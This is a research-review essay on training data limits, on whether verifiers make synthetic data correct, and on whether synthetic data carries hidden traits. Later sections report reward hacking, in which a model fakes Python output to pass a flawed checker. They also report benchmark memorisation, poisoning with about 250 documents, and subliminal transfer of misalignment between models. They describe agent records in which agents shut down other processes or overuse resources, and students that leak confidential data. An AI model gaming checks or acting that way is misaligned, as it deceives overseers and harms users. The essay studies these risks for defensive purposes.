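Researchers measured most of these gains on 100 million to 400 million tokens, about a millionth of the estimated stock. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues used up to 1.6 billion. Their best recipe was about five times as data-efficient as the standard one at all four dataset sizes.

They then fitted a curve of the form $L = E + A/D^{\alpha}$ to each recipe. The exponents were 0.23 to 0.24, and the minimum losses, $E$, were 1.89 to 1.96. If two recipes have the same $E$ and $\alpha$, the gain is the same for any amount of text:

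$$k = \left(\frac{A_{\text{standard}}}{A_{\text{best}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In theory, $E$ should be the same, because with unlimited text and computation, any good recipe should reduce the loss to the part that comes from text being unpredictable. The team therefore predicts that the gain will persist with much more text, though it expects the curves to be noisy.

A small error in $E$ would change this prediction completely. The standard recipe's curve is $1.89 + 1.30/D^{0.23}$, with $D$ in billions of tokens. Suppose the best recipe has the same exponent and a gain of 5.17 at 200 million tokens, but a minimum of 1.96, at the other end of the fitted range. Its gain would then shrink as follows:

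| Unique tokens | Gain if the minimums are equal | Gain if they differ by 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 1.6 billion | 5.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 billion | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 billion | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 3.5 trillion | 5.2 | 1.0 |

The two columns are hard to tell apart at 1.6 billion tokens, the largest dataset in the study, but at 3.5 trillion one gives 2.4 extra years and the other gives none. An error in the opposite direction would make the gain grow. Xu and colleagues, who trained on samples of the same web dataset, fitted a minimum of 0.306. Their gain of 1.3 also depends on the scaling law. At 400 million tokens, the law they chose gave the lowest estimate of the four they tried.

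Laws for repeated text disagree even more. Chai and Xiong found that, compared with the same amount of fresh text, repetition raises the loss by

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = (R-1)\frac{N}{U},$$

in bits per byte, where $R$ is the number of epochs and $N$ the number of parameters. The formula fits their small models well. Now apply it to a model with 15 trillion parameters, trained for four epochs on 75 trillion unique tokens. Then $z$ is 0.6 and the penalty is about 0.012 bits per byte, or roughly 0.03 in the units of the Chinchilla law. By the corrected Chinchilla law, replacing those 75 trillion tokens with 300 trillion fresh ones would lower the loss by only 0.007. Repeating the text would therefore do more harm than good.

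Muennighoff's formula implies that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text, so the two laws lead to opposite conclusions at the scale where a data wall would matter. Chai and Xiong don't extrapolate their formula that far, and there's no reason to trust it there, but there isn't much more reason to trust Muennighoff's more encouraging one.

Min's follow-up, the largest, used up to 3 billion unique tokens and supports the idea that careful training gets much more out of repeated text. With all the improvements, the best number of epochs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 billion tokens was 32. Chai and Xiong, who used one training recipe, found that about four was best for a 2-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text. Min also found that more epochs were useful as the dataset grew. Min left out ensembles because of the compute needed to run them, so the study doesn't test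 the fivefold or tenfold claims.

### The cost in computation and time

A method that gets more from limited text can still put a developer behind schedule, because it needs more computation. The Slowrun ensemble processed 25.6 times as many tokens as the recipe it matched. If that ratio held for large models of equal size, the developer would need 25.6 times the computation that the same result would take with fresh text. If available computation grows fourfold a year, an increase of that size takes 2.3 years. The ensemble would raise the limit on what the text can support, but each improvement would arrive 2.3 years later than with plentiful text. Mandal and colleagues' later method matched the same result with only about 56 epochs in total, which would cut the delay to 1.2 years.

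Training for many epochs also takes a long time, however many chips a developer owns, because each adjustment to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one. Small batches require more adjustments. Min estimated that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens would need about 214 epochs to get nearly all the benefit of repetition. That would take 22.6 years on 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

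That run would use about $9 \times 10^{26}$ operations, less than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A large developer could afford that much computation, but the run would take too long. Splitting the model across eight times as many chips would shorten it to about six years, and in Min's simulation, splitting the model further didn't make the run any faster. Min calls the example illustrative because it extrapolates far beyond the 3 billion tokens used in the experiments.

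A developer with a deadline has to use larger batches and fewer epochs, and gives up some of the gain. Ensembles suit a deadline better because their members can train at the same time.

### Forecasts and a deciding experiment

Forecasters who expect a slowdown give different reasons for it. Q Labs argues that data will eventually limit intelligence because, under scaling laws, data and computation must increase together. In a 2026 discussion of his series on AI, the philosopher Toby Ord expected appreciable slowing from 2027, but that series is about computation, not text.

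In 2025, Epoch AI expected growth in training computation to return soon to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long". It named shortages of high-quality text and training environments as possible obstacles. It also expected reasoning training to keep growing rapidly for a year or so, and that period is now about over. Growth in the capabilities index hasn't slowed, but a slowdown in training would take some months to show up in released models.

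A larger version of Kim and colleagues' experiment could settle how much time the methods buy. Their best ensemble had five models, each with seven parameters for every unique token, and the recipe uses 16 epochs. Training the same design would take about $3.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations on 10 billion unique tokens, a little over half of Chinchilla's total, and $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ on 100 billion, about 7% of Grok 4's. The baseline would have to be trained just as carefully, including with small batches and freshly shuffled text.

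The five-model ensemble had a gain of 3.75 on 200 million tokens. If the gain is the same on 100 billion tokens, the case for about two extra years becomes much stronger. If it falls by half, as in the example with unequal minimums, the methods would probably add very little time at the scale of the whole web.

The same models could help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. Researchers could give identical reinforcement learning to a model trained on scarce text and one trained on plentiful text, then test both again. If the difference in performance disappears on mathematics and coding but remains on rarely discussed subjects, developers can make up for missing text only where they can check the answers.

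## Can checks show that synthetic data is correct and useful?

A developer who can check answers doesn't need a teacher that is always right. The teacher writes many examples, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the developer trains a student on the accepted examples. The student can then be the teacher in the next round.

This generate-verify-retrain loop depends on good answers being easier to recognise than to produce. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to predict the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard calculation in linear algebra. The model's top-ranked answer was within 1% of the truth for 19% of matrices, but at least one of its 50 candidate answers was that accurate for 60% of them. The model often produced an accurate answer without ranking it first, so a verifier that can pick out accurate answers adds information the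 model lacks.

### Filtering examples and rewarding answers

A filter produces a fixed dataset. The developer discards the rejected examples and trains the student to imitate the rest. In reinforcement learning there is no fixed dataset. The model attempts each problem several times, the verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$ of 0 or 1, and the training program compares each attempt with the others:

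$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight attempts pass, each pass gets $A = 1.73$ and each failure gets $A = -0.58$. Training makes the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely, so the model gradually writes more of whatever the verifier accepts.

That makes wrongly accepted answers much more dangerous in reinforcement learning. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and added deliberate faults to a perfect checker. When the checker rejected some correct answers, training was mostly just slower. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code with an invented output. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports that accuracy then fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under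 the correct checker. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less damage, with accuracy levelling off at 64.3%, because the model could add that word and still do the sum.

The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. A filter with the "python" fault would let in only the faulty examples that the teacher happened to write, and a reviewer could estimate from a sample how many there were. During reinforcement learning, however, an error rate measured beforehand may be out of date within a few dozen steps.

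### How reliable are the verifiers?

A verifier can accept wrong answers, which puts mistakes into the dataset, or reject right ones, which wastes computation and may narrow the range of examples.

Proof checkers come closest to certainty. A mathematician or a model writes the problem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. But as *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone who translates a problem about whole numbers into one about positive numbers may get a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found 16 problems in a widely used benchmark that had no solution as written, because of errors such as missing brackets. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that automatically translates answers into formal statements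 and then tries to prove them, and about 15% of the answers it accepts are wrong.

*Answer matching* compares the final answer with a known one. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers it accepts are right, but it rejects 7% to 14% of right answers, often because of formatting. On general science questions, it rejects 42% to 65% of right answers. It also does not check the reasoning, which makes up most of a worked solution, and the student model trains on the whole solution.

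*Unit tests* run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They often miss faults that appear only on other inputs. Giving HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80 times as many tests lowered models' pass rates by up to 29%.

*Model judges* can assess almost anything, but they tend to accept too much. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based matcher accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Judges are also exploitable. Llama-3-70B approved single symbols or stock openings such as "Thought Process:" 81% of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 approved them 6% of the time. Adding judges helps less than it should because they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

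*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) matches answers by rule and has a small model re-examine only the rejected ones, which takes little compute. This recovers some right answers, but the model can also accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected.

*People* usually set the standard for judging other verifiers, but they make mistakes too. Their record in checking code benchmarks is a reason to be cautious about relying on expert review.

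### Tests that three experts had approved

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software bugs, each with unit tests that a correct fix should pass. Three software engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit, published in February, of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%:

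- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded particular details of the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, so at least 16% of the full set has flaws that the original reviewers missed.

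These flaws mostly cause the tests to reject correct solutions. A model that has memorised the original fix can reproduce the function's name and pass, while a model that solves the problem independently may fail. Using these tests to filter synthetic data would therefore favour memorised solutions. The tests can also accept fixes that are known to be wrong. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker found such a fix for 28.5% of the problems sampled.

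OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers flagged 249 tasks, and AI agents supervised by a researcher flagged 200. The two groups disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. A LessWrong user, commenting in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported that a separate audit found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

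### From the verifier's error rate to the dataset's

A buyer of synthetic data wants to know how many of the accepted examples are wrong. This depends on the teacher as well as the verifier. Suppose a share $p$ of the teacher's answers is wrong, and the verifier keeps right answers with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. The share of wrong answers in the filtered dataset is

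$$w = \frac{p\psi}{p\psi + (1-p)\phi}.$$

The table applies this to the MATH-500 judge and to a stricter one, AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones in another test cited by Gupta and Joshi:

| Teacher's error rate | Wrong answers kept by the lenient judge | Wrong answers kept by the strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% of the dataset | 0.4% |
| 50% | 29% | 3% |
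| 80% | 62% | 12% |

The judges were tested on different wrong answers, and the strict judge's were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to reject. The table also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same as the problems get harder and the teacher changes. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing.

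Feng and colleagues proved a surprisingly optimistic result about such filters. For a simple classifier choosing between two labels, trained on unlimited filtered data, the outcome depends on whether $p$ is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1 + \psi/\phi}.$$

The classifier becomes perfectly accurate below this threshold and perfectly wrong above it. The threshold is where $w$ equals one half. If right labels outnumber wrong ones, the mistakes cancel out in a large enough dataset. With no filter, the threshold is 50%. The lenient judge's rates would raise it to 71%, so a teacher could be wrong on most questions and still produce a good student.

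The proof requires that the mistakes are not systematic. If a teacher always gets the same kind of question wrong and the judge always accepts those answers, more data only reinforces the error.

The threshold was also a good guide in two experiments that the theory doesn't cover. On the eigenvalue task, a student trained on 10 million unfiltered answers did worse than its teacher, which had trained on 200,000 correct ones. A perfect filter nearly doubled the accuracy. In the other experiment, Llama 2 wrote news summaries and several methods were used to select the best. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were no more useful than a random choice, as predicted from its low $p_\star$. Llama 2's own selections did improve the student, and the team attributes this to the additional news articles Llama 2 summarised. A developer can calculate $p_\star$ before training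 anything, but needs a sample with known right answers.

### What repeated checking converges to

Yi and colleagues studied what happens when the verifier is itself biased and the loop runs many times. In their linear regression, the verifier has its own estimate of the weights, $\theta_c$, and accepts an example with inputs $x$ and answer $y$ if

$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\lVert x \rVert + \sigma_c.$$

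The left side is the distance between the example's answer and the answer the verifier's estimate would give. The right side is the tolerance, where $r$ allows for error in the verifier's weights and $\sigma_c$ allows for random noise in the answer. Error in the weights matters more when the input's norm $\lVert x \rVert$ is larger.

The effect is easiest to follow when there is only one number to learn. Suppose the true value is 10, answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, and the verifier's estimate is 10.5. It accepts answers within 1 of that, between 9.5 and 11.5. In each round the model generates answers around its current estimate, and the average of the accepted ones becomes the new estimate. With unlimited examples, their update rule gives:

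| Round | Poor initial model | Good initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 10.20 |
| 1 | 10.89 | 10.41 |
| 2 | 10.61 | 10.47 |
| 3 | 10.53 | 10.49 |
| Limit | 10.50 | 10.50 |

Filtering pulls every model towards the same value, the verifier's estimate. This reduces *variance*, the error from learning from a small and unrepresentative sample, but adds *bias* because the estimate differs from the true value. The poor model improves a lot, while the good one gets steadily worse.

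A narrower tolerance speeds this up without changing the endpoint. Near the limit, each round removes about 71% of the remaining distance. If the verifier accepted only answers within 0.5 of its estimate, each round would remove 92%, and the model would still end at 10.5.

If the verifier is unbiased, the model's expected squared error after one round is approximately

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{m}{n_1} + \frac{m^2}{n_0}\right),$$

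compared with $\sigma^2/n_0$ before. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the answers, $n_0$ is the number of real examples, $n_1$ is the number of accepted synthetic ones, and $m$ is the fraction of the answers' variance that remains after filtering, about 0.29 for a tolerance of 1. Unlimited synthetic data removes the first term and leaves 8% of the original error. Even a perfect verifier therefore needs several rounds.

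The team tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. A model trained on 500 real images generated new ones, and a second network, trained to tell real digits from generated ones, kept the most realistic 10% of each digit. After 40 rounds, the best model scored 21.17 on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. The images degenerated when the team did not use the filter.

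The strong verifier had trained on all 60,000 real images, while the model started with 500. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can pass on what a verifier has learned, but not that 500 images can replace the full set. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and the weakest made the model worse. On a separate measure of how well the model accounted for unseen images, results improved for about 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse.

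The language experiment has a similar limitation, because its filter needed a human-written summary of every training article. SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, first learned to summarise news from one-eighth of a dataset. In each of 15 rounds, it then summarised the training articles and trained on the one-eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Its test score rose and then levelled off, while without filtering the score barely changed.

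This is a serious problem for a developer at the data wall, who has no more human text to train a better verifier on. Mathematics and code are different because a proof checker or a running program applies fixed rules and needs no training text.

### When stricter checking teaches less

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can choose examples with little to teach. Sheen and Zhou (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, also used linear regression, but their verifier knows the truth and accepts any answer within a distance $\delta$ of it. The share it accepts is roughly

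$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\tilde\sigma^2 + d/n}}\right),$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the amount of randomness added when generating answers, $d$ is the number of weights and $n$ the number of real examples. $\sqrt{d/n}$ is the typical error of the model that writes the answers.

If the model adds little randomness, the filter mostly accepts answers the model could already predict well, so training on them changes little. With more randomness, some answers to questions the model usually gets wrong happen to be close to the truth, and the filter keeps those. Too much randomness does harm, so an intermediate amount works best.

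Stricter checking can also make a model worse when a developer updates only some of its weights, a common way to save money. Errors in the frozen weights add noise to the accepted examples, and averaging out that noise takes many examples. With 100 weights, 10,000 real examples and $\tilde\sigma = 0.5$, a tolerance of 0.1 accepts about 20% of answers and a tolerance of 0.01 accepts about 2%. The stricter tolerance produces a more accurate dataset, but because that dataset is about a tenth the size, it may produce a worse model.

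Yi and colleagues study the effect of a biased verifier over many rounds, while Sheen and Zhou study how strict an exact verifier should be. Feng and colleagues treat mistakes as noise that cancels out. All three papers rely on linear models, so their formulas can't be used to set a threshold for a language model. They agree that the share of correct examples isn't enough to predict how useful a dataset will be. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy isn't enough to predict how useful a trained judge will be, either. One judge graded answers far more accurately than a rule-based matcher, but using it for reinforcement learning raised the final score by only 0.8 points.

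### Trials with small models

Developers can measure usefulness directly by training on the data. Since a full-size run is too expensive for a test, they train small *proxy models* that differ only in their datasets and compare their losses or benchmark scores. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, about one four-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

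The ranking of datasets can change with scale. Mohri and colleagues' smallest models learned most from filtered text, while larger ones eventually did best on the unfiltered crawl. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the best share of synthetic textbooks was often under 5% in small runs and grew in larger ones. Using small runs to choose data for large ones would have led to too much filtering in the first case and too few synthetic textbooks in the second.

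Suppose, for illustration, that the losses on two datasets follow

$$L_1 = 2.10 + \frac{0.9}{N^{0.3}}, \qquad L_2 = 2.00 + \frac{1.1}{N^{0.3}},$$

with $N$ in hundreds of millions of parameters. The first dataset wins by 0.10 at 100 million parameters and by 0.04 at 300 million. The two are equal at about 1 billion, and above that the second wins. Every proxy below that size ranks them the wrong way round for a large model. A developer who trained at two or three sizes would notice the shrinking gap, so the trend is better evidence than any single ranking.

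A test can also mislead if it uses less data than the final training run. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations with a mediocre verifier, about 10,000 selected examples gave a better model than any larger number. A developer who tested a sample of that size would approve a dataset that produces a worse model when used in full. Similarly, a trial with one round of retraining could miss the later decline in Yi and colleagues' image models.

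### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark measures usefulness only if the student model hasn't trained on the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce fixes or problem descriptions from SWE-bench Verified. Gemini could do this when given only a problem's ID.

A teacher model that has memorized a test question can reproduce it in different words, for example by changing the names and numbers in a mathematics problem or turning a multiple-choice question into a short dialogue. Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching for long runs of identical words, which would miss these versions. A teacher model that writes a million problems may also make the leak worse by rewording the same question many times.

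Even a small leak of test questions into synthetic data can distort a comparison. Suppose a student can answer 60% of a test's questions without the leak, and the synthetic data contains reworded copies of a random 10% of them. If the student gets all of those right, its score rises to $0.9 \times 60 + 10 = 64\%$. That four-point gain is larger than most of the differences Niklaus and colleagues measured between synthetic formats.

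Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which a benchmark was badly misleading. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The gains largely vanished on a newer exam, and Llama models improved little or got worse. A later study explained the gains by arguing that the Qwen model had probably memorised many of the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

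Researchers still disagree about what caused the gains. Other explanations are that training strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in code, or that strong models benefit from almost any training. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who relied on this benchmark would have concluded that worthless feedback was useful. Comparing the results with those from random rewards, or from the same amount of unfiltered synthetic data, exposes the mistake. So does a test written after the training data for both the student and the teacher was collected.

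### What a certificate could claim

A certificate for formal mathematical proofs could state that a named version of the Lean kernel accepted every proof. A separate check is needed to show that the formal statements match the intended problems. If mathematicians examine $n$ randomly chosen statements and find no mismatches, the mismatch rate in the full dataset is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so finding none in a sample of 300 supports a claim of under 1%. For worked solutions in ordinary language, answer matching can support a claim about the final answers, but the reasoning has to be checked on a separate sample.

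For code, the claim could be that every program passes a stated set of tests. The certificate should also report how often those tests accepted programs known to be faulty, including programs written to fool the tests. Claiming that the programs are correct on every input would also require a proof. Gupta and Joshi's recommendations for reporting verifier errors would suit either kind of certificate. They recommend reporting the verifier's exact version and settings, and separate rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, measured on the answers it had to judge.

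History has few answers that a program can check. A verifier can confirm that a date or quotation matches a named source, or that a rewritten page adds nothing to the original. The certificate could then cover the data's faithfulness to its sources, with an error rate estimated from a human-checked sample, but not the accuracy of the sources themselves. For a disputed question, such as the causes of a war, there may be no agreed answer to check against.

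Medicine has more agreed answers, but they change, and a good reply depends on the patient. Developers therefore often give a model judge a *rubric*, a list of points that a good reply should cover. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the medical points that replies had missed and rejected 6.8% of those they had covered. The study measured these errors against the verdicts of a panel of leading models, so the error rate by doctors' standards could be higher. As training went on, the share of newly credited points that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%.

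Using a stronger judge avoided that rise, but judges that compared whole replies without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had left out much of what makes a reply good. A certificate for medical data could therefore state that a named judge accepted each reply under a rubric of a given date, and how often doctors disagreed with the judge on a random sample. A model retrained on such data for many rounds would probably learn the judge's errors as well as its knowledge.

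## Can inspection show that synthetic data carries no hidden traits?

A dataset can be correct and useful and still change a student model in ways the developer doesn't want. The simplest check is to read a random sample, which can show that the share of bad documents is low. That is good enough for ordinary mistakes, because a few wrong answers among millions do little harm. It is much less reassuring if a few documents are enough to give the student an unwanted trait.

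### How much a reviewer would have to read

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 harmful documents affected models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models had trained on far more clean text, but this didn't protect them. The researchers tested only a simple, low-stakes behaviour, and they don't know whether the same number of documents would be enough for larger models or more dangerous behaviours.

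At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. Suppose a reviewer reads a random fraction $f$ of them and recognises each bad document with probability $q$. The chance of catching at least one of 250 is

$$1 - (1 - fq)^{250}.$$

A reviewer who recognises every bad document on sight has to read 1.2% of the dataset, about 3.1 million documents, for a 95% chance of finding one. At three minutes each, that is 77 years of full-time work. Software can read everything, so in practice the chance of recognising a bad document matters more:

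| Bad documents the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding any in a sample of 3.1 million | Chance after reading all 260 million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 26% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 22% |

A stricter reviewer catches more bad documents but also flags more clean ones. Wrongly flagging one clean document in 1,000 would leave 260,000 to check again.

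The calculation assumes that a few documents are bad and the rest are clean. But in text from a single teacher model, a trait may leave a faint statistical trace across the whole dataset without making any single example look wrong.

### Preferences carried by numbers

Alex Cloud and co-authors described this effect, subliminal learning, in a paper published in Nature in April 2026. Their basic experiment has five steps:

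1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction to a model, tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the owl prompt, trains on the remaining answers.
5. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

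*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student named owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. To rule out that training on any numbers has this effect, the researchers also trained a control student on numbers that the same model generated without the owl prompt.

The control matters because the differences can be large. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, independently repeated the experiment and added politicians. When asked about politicians, a control student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. A student trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to love Trump mentioned him in about 78%.

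Cloud and co-authors also trained a teacher to be *misaligned*, meaning that it behaved harmfully across a broad range of situations. Its students became misaligned too, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations. Code and worked solutions to mathematics problems also transmitted traits in their experiments.

Although the misalignment result is more worrying, most follow-up research uses favourite animals, which are harmless and easy to measure. But *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if every teacher in an experiment favours its animal, the experiment can't show whether the student learns to prefer owls or only to mention them more often.

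### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and co-authors proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small training step on text the teacher wrote, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that acquiring a trait changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta$. Its outputs on the number task then change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each parameter. The student takes a step that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With a learning rate of $\eta$, that step is $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and its overlap with the teacher's change is

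$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher unless the trait has no effect on the outputs. This holds whether the outputs are numbers, code or prose. If the student starts from different parameters, the difference between the two models' outputs is no longer $J\Delta$, and the argument fails.

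The theorem covers only a single small step and doesn't show how much of the trait the student acquires. It also applies to a teacher whose parameters have changed, whereas the owl teacher was an unaltered model with a prompt. Camila Blank and co-authors helped fill this gap by finding that a system prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector during training.

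Simon Schrodi and co-authors looked for the signal in the data. When teachers with different favourite animals always write their most probable token, their datasets differ only at a few scattered tokens, which the team calls *divergence tokens*. Leaving these tokens out of the training loss removed most of the effect. But finding them requires other teachers to compare with, which a buyer of synthetic data normally doesn't have.

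### Faithful paraphrases

Many more developers train models on rewritten text than on random numbers. Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They prompted the teacher to love an animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes, without changing the meaning. They had a model judge score each paraphrase for accuracy and kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. A second judge rejected only about 2% of these. Each student trained on 10,000 paraphrases.

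These are the gains over a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the animal prompt:

| Animal | Sentences about other things | Sentences attacking the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 points | 18.1 points |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) | not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | not tested |

In the experiment in the right-hand column, a teacher prompted to love dolphins faithfully paraphrased sentences that called dolphins vicious bullies, and its student then named dolphins as its favourite animal more often. Repeated mentions of dolphins don't explain this, because paraphrases of the same sentences from an unprompted teacher produced no significant increase. A reviewer who read this dataset for bias would expect it to make the student like dolphins less.

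The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and the teacher and student were the same model. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so small shifts in meaning may have got past both judges. Still, checking paraphrases for accuracy, which would support a certificate of faithfulness to the sources, gives no protection here.

Someone could also rewrite the data with a different prompt before training on it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students still acquired the trait from paraphrased data in many of the configurations it tested.

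### Deleting the harmful steps

AI agents carry out tasks by calling software tools one after another, and developers can train them on synthetic records of such tasks. An obvious precaution is to delete harmful actions from the records before training. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) tested this with about 1,000 records per dataset. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the adversarial set, in which the agent sometimes shut down another agent's process or used resources without permission. Gemini then removed those steps to make a filtered version.

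Dixit trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on each dataset and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a simulated scenario that had nothing to do with the training tasks:

| Training data | Leaking rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini | 15.5% |
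| Adversarial, harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Adversarial | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. But only about nine points of the increase can come from the records' adversarial origin, because harmless records from the same model raised the rate to 15.5%. Earlier research found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, which may explain some of the rest.

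This experiment is weaker evidence for a *hidden* signal than the one with numbers, because deleting steps leaves gaps in the sequence, and the remaining steps may differ from those in harmless records in ways a careful reader could notice. Dixit found nothing suspicious in the names of the tools but doesn't know whether the signal lies in the wording or in the order of the steps. All the leaking rates come from one scenario with one prompt. In separate tests of scheming and of pretending to be aligned, every version of the model scored 0%.

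The result does show that a filter for harmful actions can work as intended and still leave the harm in place. Four broad safety benchmarks also failed to distinguish the datasets, because training on each dataset worsened the scores by similar amounts.

### Is it an artifact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use *LoRA*, a cheap way of adjusting an existing model. Developers freeze each large matrix of parameters, $W_0$, and train a small addition to it:

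$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

$B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and the *rank* $r$ determines how many numbers training can adjust. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full training adjusts 16 million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on this shortcut. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect was weak at very low ranks and at high ranks, and strongest in between, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when the team trained all the parameters. They suggest that a student with the right capacity matches the teacher's numbers by acquiring the preference, while other students learn the pattern of numbers directly.

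They also found that the effect depends on the prompt. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. After a student trained with this prompt on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves, it mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the same prompt was present and 12.9% when there was no system prompt. The baseline was 8.9%. Switching off the LoRA addition at just the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

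Subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, though it may still be rarer or weaker without it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports the effect after training all the parameters of Pythia-160M, an open research model with 160 million parameters. The training used plain gradient descent, with a much higher learning rate than the usual optimiser needs.

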